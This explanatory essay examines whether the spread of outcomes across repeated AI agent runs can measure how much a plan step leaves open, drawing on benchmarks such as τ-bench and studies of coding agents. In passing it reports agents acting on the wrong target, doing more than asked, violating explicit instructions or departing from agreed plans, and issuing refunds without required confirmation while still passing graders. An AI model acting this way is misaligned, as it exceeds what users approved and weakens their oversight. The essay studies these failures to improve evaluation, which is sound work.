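# Spread of outcomes across repeated agent runs as a measure of a plan step's latitude

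## Plan steps, their latitude, and what repeated runs are meant to estimate

The latitude of a plan step is the number of relevantly different ways in which an executor could carry it out and still comply with its wording. "Delete the file report_old.csv" has almost no latitude, while "Tidy up the reports folder" has a lot. One proposed way to measure latitude is to have an AI agent carry out the same step many times from the same starting point and compare the results. Larger differences would mean that the step left more open. Researchers on code generation have used a version of this idea for several years, sampling many programs for one task description and treating disagreement among them as a sign that the description is unclear. No study appears to have validated the idea on single steps of a plan, so the evidence has to come from related work on coding agents, kitchen robots, the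 interpretation of rules, and formal specification, which does not always apply closely to plan steps.

### Agents, steps and runs

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets the model act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a coding agent. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an outside service, the surrounding program (the harness) runs the proposal and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the turn ends. Any of these actions can change real files or databases, so coding agents offer approval settings that range from confirming every action to confirming none.

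A plan here is a list of instructions in ordinary language, and a plan step is one of those instructions. The executor is the agent that carries out a step with its tools, and it may or may not be the agent that wrote the plan. A run is one execution of one step from a given starting state. In ten runs of a step, the executor starts anew each time on a fresh copy of the same files and database, with the same earlier steps already done. The context of a step is everything besides its wording that the executor can use: earlier steps, files, policies, tools and the state of the environment.

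Ten such runs need not match. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), a program draws one token according to those probabilities, and that token becomes part of the input for the next draw. An early draw can therefore affect everything after it. If the model writes "no login for 6 months" in its working notes, rather than "12 months", the database query that follows will use six. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token. Even then, according to the short note *Execution indeterminism is a property of the sampling process*, floating-point rounding, the batching of requests on a server and infrastructure changes make exact repetition hard to guarantee.

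That note treats the variation as engineering noise, which affects how a model executes a reading but not which reading it chooses. This seems too simple. According to a companion note, *Agentic systems interpret underspecified instructions*, randomness also causes different readings to appear from one run to the next. For example, when asked to refactor a function for readability, one run may extract helper functions, another may rename variables, and a third may add comments. These are different ideas of readability rather than noisy versions of a single idea. Measuring latitude by repeated runs depends on the runs landing on different readings often enough for those readings to show.

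Reliability scores such as pass^k, the probability that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed, also use repeated runs, but they measure only how often the runs succeed, not how they differ.

### What someone approves when they approve a plan

A person who approves a plan before execution approves its wording, and the executor later settles whatever the wording leaves open, usually with nobody watching. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, states that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. The argument (six months or twelve, the test database or the live one) doesn't exist yet when the user approves the plan. The review adds that if the agent takes an irreversible action before it asks, the user gets a notification but has no control.

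Asking users to confirm each action could in principle fill the gap. But users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure from its maker, Anthropic, cited by Ji and colleagues. The rate may be high partly because most proposed actions are fine, though Anthropic itself gives approval fatigue as a reason for offering a more automatic mode. If people stop reading the prompts, the plan may be the last thing they read carefully.

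Ji and colleagues set out to measure how much the executor then decides by guessing. They built 69 families of tasks from DevOps (releasing and running software), such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family has 32 wordings, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how uniquely they identify the target and how far a mistake would reach. Within a family, the environment, tools and correct action stay the same. Five combinations of agent and model worked through the 2,208 prompts with confirmations switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the combination, it changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. Agents chose wrong targets mainly because of vague references such as "the old one" or "the stale config". Cues that the action would affect a shared production system did little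 to make the agents more cautious.

These tasks are single instructions that an agent carries out with tools, which makes them about the closest published evidence to plan steps. But the percentages depend on the mix of wordings. The researchers deliberately removed information from most of the 32 variants by mechanical substitution, and real plans will contain a different mix.

Several recent papers describe ways to raise the question before the work begins. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes co-planning, a form of oversight in which developer and agent draft the plan together so that the requirements come out early. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent must review a plan for ambiguity before executing it, and must ask the user about any unresolved consequential choice before starting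 the work that depends on it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on underspecified tasks, found few clarification requests when constraints were missing. It advises users to state beforehand which data an agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, rather than expect the agent to infer these limits from the goal. This advice is drawn from the findings, and nobody has tested it as an intervention. All of these approaches presuppose that somebody can tell which steps leave a consequential choice open, and a working measure of latitude would help with that.

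### An example: archiving the inactive customer accounts

Suppose a plan for cleaning up a company's customer database contains the step "Archive the inactive customer accounts". An executor has to decide at least how long an account must be idle to count as inactive (three, six, twelve or twenty-four months) and how to archive it. Archiving could mean setting a flag on the account, moving the record to a separate archive table, or exporting the record to a file and deleting it from the live database. Four periods and three operations already give twelve different executions. A person could defend any of them as archiving the inactive accounts, but their effects differ widely. An executor that flags accounts after 24 months makes a change anyone can undo in a minute, while one that exports and deletes them after three months may remove a large share of the active customers.

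The permitted set of a step is the set of all executions that comply with its wording in its context. A change in context can shrink this set even if the wording stays the same. If the project folder contains a policy file in which the company defines an inactive account as one without a login for twelve months, only three of the twelve executions remain permitted. If the file also says that archived accounts stay in the live database with their status set to "archived", only one remains.

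Context can also widen the set. In *AmbiK*, a collection of 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous instructions for a kitchen robot, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) point out that "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous in a scene with several cups but clear in a scene with one. Similarly, the archiving step gains an open choice if the database holds two tables of customer accounts, one left over from an old migration. Earlier conversation can settle such a choice, as a policy file can. If a robot has just fetched the ceramic cup, it is clear which cup it should put on the table. The dataset leaves out earlier sessions to keep comparisons between methods fair, so some of its ambiguous instructions would be clear in a real kitchen. Latitude depends on a step's context, so a figure for the sentence alone would mean little.

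### Several ways of leaving something open

The word "archive" is ambiguous in the strict sense, because it has several distinct meanings and the reader has to pick one. "Inactive" is vague, because its one meaning has no sharp boundary. An account untouched for five years is clearly inactive and one used yesterday clearly isn't, but one last used seven months ago could go either way. The step also omits any instruction on accounts with an unpaid balance and on whether to tell customers about the change. The step's author presumably left some other details open on purpose, such as the order in which the executor goes through the accounts, because they make no difference.

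These openings can look quite different over repeated runs. Ambiguity tends to produce separate clusters, with some runs flagging and others deleting. Vagueness may produce a scatter of cut-offs along a scale. An omission may produce no visible difference. For example, if no account in the test database has an unpaid balance, no run will show that the step omits instructions for unpaid balances. Deliberate freedom can produce many visibly different runs, all of them acceptable. Telling an omission from a deliberate freedom requires knowing the author's purpose, which can't be determined from the runs alone.

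High latitude is not in itself a defect in a plan step, since even fields that care about precise wording sometimes leave things open on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) notes that legislators sometimes use open language so that a law can adapt to circumstances they cannot foresee, and that open wording also makes it easier to agree on a text. It also leads to more disputes when someone has to apply the law. In software specification, a designer may leave a decision to a later stage of development and give the implementer as much freedom as possible.

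A usable definition therefore has to separate choices that matter from choices that don't, and AmbiK tries to do this. Ivanova and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous if, in the given state of the environment, at least one step in constructing a plan for it allows several choices and a second condition holds: "A wrong choice at that step may lead to undesirable consequences." Without the second condition, nearly every instruction would count as ambiguous, since a cook can always add the sauce faster or slower. AmbiK also sorts its tasks by the knowledge that resolves the choice. In 42% of the pairs the choice depends on personal preference, such as a ceramic or a glass mug, and the robot should ask. Common sense settles it in another 42.5%, and safety does in 15.5%, as with a plate that has to be safe in the microwave. In both of these groups the robot should ask less often, though needless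 questions do less harm where safety is involved. For the archiving step, this suggests asking about deletion but not about the order of the accounts.

The definition has a weakness when applied to plans. "Wrong" means wrong in the user's judgment, and every ambiguous task in AmbiK has exactly one reading that the user intended. AmbiK explicitly excludes instructions like "Bring me something sweet", which several choices would satisfy equally well, but plans contain many such instructions.

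Papers define these terms differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making clear tasks unclear by removing information. It uses "semantic ambiguity" for cases where several readings each lead to a complete and valid answer, and "underspecification" for cases where the agent cannot succeed without the missing information. Ivanova and colleagues use "underspecification" for nearly the opposite case, where many answers are right, as in "cook something delicious". Here, a step is underspecified when its wording and context leave open a choice that matters, for whatever reason.

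Pu and colleagues also give a checklist for finding openings in a step. Information can be missing about the goal (vague action verbs are one of their indicators), about constraints such as thresholds, about inputs such as the right file or database, and about background knowledge. The archiving step has a vague verb and a missing threshold, and with two customer tables it would lack an input as well. Pu and colleagues observed that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", can cause agents more trouble than deleting it. The vague phrase often leads to a confident wrong assumption, while a gap may be noticeable enough to prompt a question.

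### The permitted set and the behaviour of the executor

The permitted set, *P*, contains the executions that the step allows and does not weight them by likelihood. It depends only on the step's wording and context, not on the executor. The executor's behaviour is a probability distribution, *q*, where *q*(*a*) is the probability that a run will produce execution *a*. This distribution also depends on the wording and context, as well as on the model, its training, its temperature and its tools. Executions that count as having done the same thing belong to the same outcome class. Latitude is the number of classes that contain at least one member of *P*, and spread is the way *q* distributes runs over the classes.

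Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, draw the same distinction for programs that language models write. They separate the feasible interpretations of a task description from the distinct behaviours found among programs sampled repeatedly from a model. They also distinguish the program the user wanted, which is one member of the feasible set.

Repeated runs are samples from *q* and give no direct information about *P*. An execution can therefore fall into any of four cases, and an invented example shows how this affects the count. Suppose the policy file sets the inactivity threshold at twelve months but leaves the meaning of "archive" open, and the executor carries out the step 100 times.

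| | Produced in the runs | Never produced |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Flags the accounts (80 runs); moves them to an archive table (15 runs) | Exports the accounts to a file, then deletes them |
| Not permitted | Deletes the accounts without exporting them (5 runs) | Archives the active accounts as well |

The permitted set holds three outcome classes: flag, move, and export-and-delete. The runs also show three classes, but the third is delete without export, which is not permitted. Counting the observed classes therefore gives the correct latitude of three only by coincidence. Without the five runs that deleted without exporting, the count would have been two, which is too low. If the policy had allowed only flagging, the same 100 runs would have shown three classes for a step with a latitude of one.

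If every execution the runs produce is permitted, the number of classes in the runs can't exceed the latitude, so the count is a lower bound. That condition often fails. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports about failures of delegation, includes 763 reports (11.5%) of agents departing from the expected course of execution, such as a plan agreed with the user, and 863 (13.0%) of agents violating explicit instructions. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the shares don't measure how often an ordinary run strays, but the reports do show that users have repeatedly seen agents produce executions that weren't permitted.

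The table's "never produced" is too strict, because a model that samples its tokens may give almost any action a tiny probability. In practice, an execution counts as never produced if no feasible number of runs would show it.

A plan step can also permit actions the user does not want. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, each task has one correct target, and an agent that deletes another branch has crossed a boundary. But if the instruction was to delete "the old one" and several branches were old, the agent may have followed the wording and still failed the user. An approver would have wanted a warning in this case, because nothing in the plan's text rules out the mistake.

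### Do vague verbs have a permitted set at all?

One may object that *P* isn't a well-defined set for a word like "archive". If the executor disables a customer's login but leaves the record where it was, competent speakers will disagree about whether it has archived the account, and no fact about English settles the matter. If the set has no definite boundary, it has no definite number of classes for repeated runs to estimate.

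The objection is right that the set of compliant executions has no sharp boundary, but membership can come in degrees. To grade it, a panel of ten informed people could judge each candidate execution, with the number who accept it as compliant recorded. All ten might accept the flag, seven exporting and deleting, and three disabling the login. Latitude then depends on the acceptance threshold, so a report should give the figure for more than one threshold, such as acceptance by everyone and by at least half. A wide gap between those two figures is a warning that the step's verb may be ambiguous.

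He et al. built a similar framework for rules. An interpreter takes a set of rules and a record of an agent's observations and actions, and returns a verdict on whether the agent complied. A strategy of interpretation counts as reasonable if it relies on the text, has logical support and leads to coherent reasoning. They measure disagreement among interpreters by entropy, which is zero when all verdicts agree and grows as the verdicts divide. They used five open-weight language models as interpreters and tested 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic uses to train its models, on real chat conversations. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Telling the models how to read the rules, for example narrowly by their text or broadly by their purpose, generally reduced the disagreement.

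The procedure applies to plan steps better than its numerical results do. The rules on which judges disagreed most were ones like "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is much vaguer than an instruction to archive accounts, and the judges assessed replies in a conversation, whereas a plan step calls for actions with tools. Using models as the panel is also a problem, because all five leaned towards broad readings on average. A unanimous panel may therefore only share a habit, possibly the same one as the executor. People who will have to live with the result make better judges, but they cost more. A panel can also vote only on executions it is shown, so repeated runs are useful as a source of candidates, and the panel then decides which of them the wording permits.

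### Underdetermined and nondeterministic steps

Computer scientists who write specifications in mathematical notation faced a related problem long before language models. The Vienna Development Method (VDM), which grew out of work at IBM's laboratory in Vienna, lets a designer describe a function by a condition on its result. *Semantics of the VDM Real-Time Dialect* (Lausdahl, Coleman and Larsen, 2013) uses the textbook example of a function whose result *r* must satisfy *r* × *r* = *n*. For *n* = 9, both 3 and −3 meet the condition. VDM users call such a description loose, and this looseness can be interpreted in two ways.

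The description can be read as underdetermined or as nondeterministic. On the underdetermined reading, any of several fixed behaviours is acceptable, such as a function that always returns 3 or one that always returns −3. On the nondeterministic reading, a single implementation may return 3 now and −3 a moment later. Applying the function twice to the same input tests the difference, because the two results are always equal on the first reading, whichever implementation is used, but may differ on the second. In VDM, functions have the underdetermined reading, and operations, which may change stored data, have the nondeterministic one. Walicki and Broy (1995), in *Structured Specifications and Implementation of Nondeterministic Data Types*, describe underspecification as a choice between models of a specification and nondeterminism as a choice within one model.

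Plan steps need the same distinction, and ordinary language rarely marks it. The archiving step is underdetermined. If it runs every month, its author may accept a limit of six months or of twelve, but hardly six in March and twelve in April. The results of "Write each customer a short thank-you note" may vary freely from one run to the next. Other steps require variation. Walicki and Broy give the example of a process that merges several input channels and must not ignore any of them forever. In a plan, "Pick fifty accounts at random for an audit" is similar. An executor that picks the same fifty accounts every time violates this step, but each pick looks fine alone, so one would have to look at a series of runs to notice.

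Spread on the audit step therefore shows that the executor is following the instruction. On the archiving step, spread reveals latitude but is also a fault, because the executor doesn't keep to one definition.

An executor that always keeps to one definition is a bigger problem for the proposed measure. Overture, an open-source tool for VDM, contains an interpreter that can run many loose specifications. Lausdahl and colleagues explain that where a specification allows several behaviours, the interpreter deterministically selects one. If an expression picks any element of the set {1, 2}, the interpreter will return the same element on each of a thousand runs, so the spread is zero even though the expression has a latitude of two. A language model with its randomness switched off would behave in the same way on the archiving step, and the user still couldn't have told from the plan which definition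 of "inactive" it would use. A sentence in a plan also lacks the list of alternatives that one can, at least in principle, write out for a formal specification.

### Five assumptions behind reading latitude off spread

To get from the spread of a set of runs to the latitude of the step, one has to assume five things.

1. The grouping into outcome classes is right. Two runs that flag the same accounts in a different order belong in one class. Two runs that both end with the message "312 accounts archived" belong in different classes if one flagged the accounts and the other deleted them.
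2. There are enough runs. If the executor exports and deletes in one run out of ten, five runs will miss this with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With thirty runs the probability falls to about 4%.
3. The variation comes from the wording. A timeout, a failed tool call or a slip in a query also makes runs differ. So can a change in the order of a listing: an executor that always takes the first matching table looks erratic if the tables arrive in a different order each time. Ji and colleagues guard against this by changing the instruction alone and holding everything else fixed.
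4. The executor visits what is permitted. The Overture interpreter shows how completely this can fail, and Richter and Papadakis report that coding models often collapse, that is, give one and the same reading in every sample of an unclear task.
5. The agents in the test stand for the readers who matter. Those may be a different model that will execute the plan next month, or the manager who approves it and has never thought of archiving as deletion. He and colleagues found that models differ in how broadly they read a rule by default, so one agent's habits are a poor guide to another's.

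Violating these assumptions can make the estimate of latitude too low or too high. Too few runs, or an executor that always interprets the step the same way, can only lower it. Failed tool calls and overly fine grouping of outcomes tend to raise it. Overestimates are easier to catch, because an approver can open two differing runs and check whether the step's wording allows both. When all the runs agree, the approver has no such pair to compare and can't tell from the runs whether the step is worded tightly or loosely.

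## What pass^k measures and what it leaves out

Researchers who test AI agents often report pass^k, but this score is a very limited measure of a plan step's latitude because it counts only successes.

### Two scores from the same runs

If an executor completes a step successfully with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that all *k* runs succeed is *p*ᵏ, called pass^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, called pass@k. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works, while pass^k is the relevant one for a company whose agent serves ten customers in a row.

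Nobody knows *p*, so testers have to estimate both scores from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. Putting *c*/*n* in place of *p* is the obvious method, but on average it gives too high a value for pass^k and too low a value for pass@k. A better method considers every group of *k* runs that one could pick from the *n*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains the usual estimator of pass@k in this way, and the same argument works for pass^k. Each group is a sample of *k* independent runs, so it consists entirely of successes with probability *p*ᵏ. The share of such groups among all groups therefore equals pass^k on average. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, the estimate is

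pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

A group contains no success only if all its members come from the *n* − *c* failures, which gives

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With ten runs, eight successes and *k* = 3, there are 120 groups of three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. With only two failures, every group contains a success, so the estimate of pass@3 is exactly 1. A success in the next three runs still isn't certain, because an executor with *p* = 0.8 would fail three times in a row about once in 125 cases.

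The estimates become very rough when *k* is close to *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulation, computes a pass^8 of 2.2% from the same eight successes in ten runs and interprets it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. One more success would have raised the figure to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. If the true success rate is 0.8, the chance of eight successes in a row is about 17%. The estimator is right on average over many evaluations, but a single evaluation of ten runs can be far off.

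Both formulas also need runs that don't affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave the external state unchanged for later ones. Starting each run on a fresh copy of the database meets this condition. Testers also need more than one run, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that reported success rates too often rest on a single run.

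For one plan step, pass^k contains no more information than the plain success rate, because *c* and *n* determine the estimate for every *k*. The score is more informative when testers average it over many tasks, because the average also depends on whether the failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them.

### τ-bench and its single correct outcome

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle. The agent talks with this customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and must follow a written company policy. Afterwards a program compares the database with the expected final state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o, the best model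 at the time, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

Those models are now more than two years old, but newer ones still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a similar benchmark with 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single runs and had a pass^20 of 47.53%. For the open-weight model Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.37% and 17.60%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 51.70% of single runs and had a pass@20 of 89.35%, but its pass^20 was 10.93%.

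If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would complete twenty runs in a row on about 0.03% of them. Its much higher pass^20 means its successes are concentrated on tasks it nearly always completes. Qwen3.8-27B has many more tasks that it completes on only some runs. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate in an attempt to separate repeatability from success. On tasks fully translated into five Asian languages, the least successful of its three models had the highest ratio. For a single step, the ratio is *p*², so it adds no information beyond *p* there either.

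These results are less useful for measuring latitude than they look, because the benchmarks' builders tried to remove it beforehand. Yao and colleagues wanted each task to have exactly one correct final database. They wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent, read through the run, and reworded the instruction until they were certain it was unambiguous. If an instruction didn't name a payment method, for example, the customer might choose a different one each time, which would change the final database. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with few or no successes.

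In doing this, they used repeated runs to find unclear wording, which is close to the proposal examined here, and then removed it. An agent can still vary its phrasing and the order in which it looks things up, but it should no longer face any choice that would affect the grade. Li and colleagues likewise discarded tasks with ambiguous goals. Even so, a later audit of τ-bench found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including ambiguous specifications.

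The setting differs from a plan step in two more ways. First, the polished instruction goes to the simulated customer, and the agent learns its contents by asking, while an executor carrying out an approved plan may have nobody to ask. Second, the customer adds variation. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and the customer's to one, so two runs could differ because the customer worded the request differently. The percentages therefore apply poorly to plan steps, though the builders' method of finding unclear instructions applies better.

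### Equal scores for unequal behaviour

The step "Archive the inactive customer accounts" had twelve defensible executions, one for each combination of four idle periods and three operations. The table shows five invented sets of ten runs, with a grader that accepts either all twelve executions or only one.

| What the ten runs did | What the grader accepts | Outcome classes in the runs | pass^3 |
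|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged accounts idle for twelve months | Any of the twelve executions | 1 | 1 |
| Each used a different combination of period and operation | Any of the twelve executions | 10 | 1 |
| All deleted the accounts without exporting them | Any of the twelve executions | 1 | 0 |
| Each made a different mistake | Any of the twelve executions | 10 | 0 |
| Five flagged accounts idle for twelve months, five moved the same accounts to an archive table | Only flagging after twelve months | 2 | 0.08 |

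The first two rows have the same perfect score, but an approver would learn far more about the step's openness from the second. In the last row, all ten runs complied with the wording, and the score is low only because the grader accepts one reading. A tightly worded step can also score 0.08. If an executor must delete the file report_old.csv and the file server times out in five of ten runs, pass^3 is again 10/120.

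If the grader accepts exactly the executions in the permitted set *P*, *p* is the total probability that the executor's distribution *q* gives to *P*. pass^k then measures compliance, which is how dependably the executor stays inside *P*. The calculation doesn't include how many outcome classes *P* contains or how many of them the executor uses. If the grader accepts only one outcome class, *p* is the probability of that class, and every other execution counts as a failure even if the step's wording permits it.

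Some real test results resemble the fourth row. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports three attempts per task by GLM-5.3-Flash. The model never succeeded on one group of 18 tasks, so pass^3 and pass@3 were both zero. Yet the benchmark's "mean spread" was higher for that group (0.202) than for a group of 48 tasks with both successes and failures (0.166). This is one model on a small group of tasks, but it shows that a model can fail every attempt and still behave differently from one attempt to the next.

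Successful runs can also differ in ways that pass^k doesn't measure. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can issue a refund without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires and still pass, because the final database is correct. Pass^k counts that run the same as one in which the agent asked first.

Adding more test conditions doesn't make pass^k measure how large the set of correct outcomes is. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) computes pass^k while rewording the instructions and making tools fail at set rates. In a small study of 20 tasks with two runs per condition, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions contained paraphrases, distracting details and corrections. The rewordings were meant to leave the correct end state unchanged, so the drop shows how sensitive the agent is to phrasing when the set of correct outcomes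 stays fixed.

### Consistency of outcomes, actions and resources

Other measures retain more of what happened in a run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability, four of which describe how closely repeated runs agree. They ran each of 15 models five times per task on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had survived the audit and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, running code and reading files.

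Their measure of outcome consistency for one task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now the observed share of successful runs. It is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Eight successes in ten give 0.36, and so do two in ten. The measure separates steady failure from erratic failure, which pass^k doesn't do. But it still depends only on the success rate, and the first four rows of the table above would all score 1.

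Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each pair of runs, and there are two versions of it:

- The first version counts how often each type of action occurs in a run and turns the counts into proportions. The score is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is zero if they are identical.
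- The second version takes account of order. For each pair it finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides this by the length of the longer sequence. The score is 1 minus the average over all pairs.

Suppose one archiving run reads the policy file, lists the tables and then updates the accounts, while another does the first two steps in reverse order. Both contain the same types of action, so they score 1 on the first version. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of three actions, so they score only 1/3 on the second, even if both runs archived the same accounts. Now suppose both runs query the accounts and update them, but one uses six months and the other twelve. They score 1 on both versions despite the difference that matters most to the customers, because the sequences record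 types of action and not the values passed to the tools.

Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary across runs. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and take exp(−average). The score is 1 if every run uses the same amount of each resource, and about 0.74 if the average ratio is 0.3. They include only successful runs, so that runs that broke off early don't distort the score.

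Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The agents were much more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order of the actions, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Resource use varied considerably, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. If they are right, repeated runs of a more capable executor may also reveal more of a step's permitted set.

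Of these measures, trajectory consistency retains the most information about latitude. Flagging accounts and exporting them to a file usually require different tools, so a step that permits either can produce visibly different sequences. But the score also falls when runs do harmless things in a different order, and it doesn't show how many kinds of run there were, only how much the runs differ. Resource use is a weak hint at best, since a retry after a failed call and a different method can both increase it. The researchers also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which suits a test of reliability but suppresses some of the variation that would reveal different readings of a step.

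Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can be desirable, and suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the total for open-ended creative work. None of their measures compares the final states of two runs, which would show more directly what a step left open. Li and colleagues' test environment extracts the records needed for such a comparison, namely the changes each run made to the stored data, but uses them only to decide whether the run passed.

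### What a mixed result on one step can show

If a step is run repeatedly from the same starting state, and the grader always gives the same verdict on the same result, then a mix of passes and fails proves that the executor's behaviour varies in a way that affects the grade. The runs must include at least two outcome classes. The mixed score sets no upper limit on the number of classes, and one of the two may lie outside the permitted set.

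Runs often fail for reasons other than the wording of the instruction. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail runs of GPT-4o and traced four to a typing error or ambiguity in the instruction and 36 to the agent, which had mostly supplied wrong details or misapplied the policy. In tests by Li and colleagues, about 80% of failed runs, on average across models, failed because the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Both teams had tried to remove unclear tasks first, so wording may account for a larger share of failures on ordinary plan steps. Nobody seems to have measured that share.

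Rabanser and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. Leaving out the 24 faulty airline tasks raised the agents' accuracy but did not reliably raise their consistency. If unclear wording were a major source of mixed results, consistency might have risen too. However, some of the faulty tasks had a wrong answer key, which can make a capable agent fail every time and so count as perfectly consistent.

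When some runs of a step pass and others fail, a team that already has a pass-or-fail check can still use the score to choose which runs to read. A reviewer can compare a run that passed with one that failed. If both followed the plan's wording, the grader requires a choice that the plan doesn't specify. If the failed run ignored the instruction or hit a broken tool, the wording may be fine. When every run passes, the score gives the reviewer no reason to read any of them, even if they archived the accounts in ten different ways.

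## Repeating a single step and deciding which runs did the same thing

To compare runs by what they did, rather than by whether they passed, a tester needs runs that start from the same point and a rule for deciding which of them did the same thing. For one plan step, a tester can collect the runs as follows:

1. Carry out the plan once up to the step, and save the environment and the executor's history at that point.
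2. For each run, restore the saved state and history on a separate copy.
3. Let the executor carry out the step, with the same model, settings and tools each time.
4. Stop the run at an end point chosen in advance.
5. Keep all tool calls with their arguments and results, all messages to the user, and the final state.

### Saving and restoring the starting state

The state before the step "Archive the inactive customer accounts" includes the customer database, the project files and the conversation so far, as well as less visible things such as the random seed. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) tests customer-service agents by saving a conversation partway through and resuming it. Before each customer message, the method saves the conversation history, the state of the agent, its tools and the simulated customer, and the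 random seed. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CUA-Master* (2026) describes snapshots of the whole virtual machine and a record of the active applications, window layout and relevant files.

A tester can also rebuild the state by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes this for coding agents, whose saved responses go through the same program that handles new ones. The method in *ReplayRCA* (2026) checks that every repeated action returns the same output as it did originally, byte for byte. Rebuilding works only if the environment responds the same way each time, and it repeats side effects too, such as emailing customers again if an earlier step emailed them.

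Snapshots can be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, in an experiment without a language model. A fixed script played the agent, and its tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls. The researchers restored identical snapshots at 24 points and compared what happened next with the original run. Copies started from the same random seed agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

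Without a fixed seed, the copies also differed from one another, at 17 and 22 of the 24 points. The script had no latitude, but a tester who compared every call would still have found spread. Giving all runs the same tool failures prevents this, but the batch then covers only one pattern of failures, so a tester may want to repeat it with a few other seeds.

More runs don't correct a badly restored state. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which tests a training method for coding agents, notes that averaging over more samples generally can't remove a systematic shift. If the restored database lacks half its accounts, a hundred runs give a precise estimate for the wrong database. The executor must also carry no memory from one run to the next. *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark of moral choices, keeps the model's memory fixed so that its repeated choices count as draws from a single distribution.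 Otherwise, an executor that saves notes between tasks could copy in run two the definition of "inactive" it chose in run one.

### Why repeating the whole plan does not isolate a step

Repeating a single step is more complicated than running the whole plan ten times, but it prevents differences in earlier steps from affecting the results. For example, the step "Clean up duplicate accounts" might come before the archiving step. If one run merges the duplicates and another deletes the older copies, the archiving step starts from two different databases, and the runs may archive different numbers of accounts even if they interpret "inactive" the same way. If an executor can carry out each of five steps in two ways, there are 32 possible combinations, so ten full runs could easily all differ without showing which step was responsible. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which tests changes to the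 information an agent sees, gives a similar reason for not rerunning full tasks: the later execution may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much fixing the start of a run makes its outcome more repeatable. They repeated each of 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks in two ways. Full repeats started from the original task. Partial repeats reused the recorded results of all model and tool calls up to a chosen point and continued live from there. Both used a temperature of zero, yet the same failure recurred in only 67.97% of the full repeats and 80.78% of the partial ones. Some of the variation therefore came from before the chosen point. These figures concern failures of whole tasks by teams of agents, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a single plan step.

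A fixed history covers only one of the situations in which the step may have to run. If the duplicates step can plausibly end in two ways, a tester can save both resulting states, run a batch from each and report the results separately.

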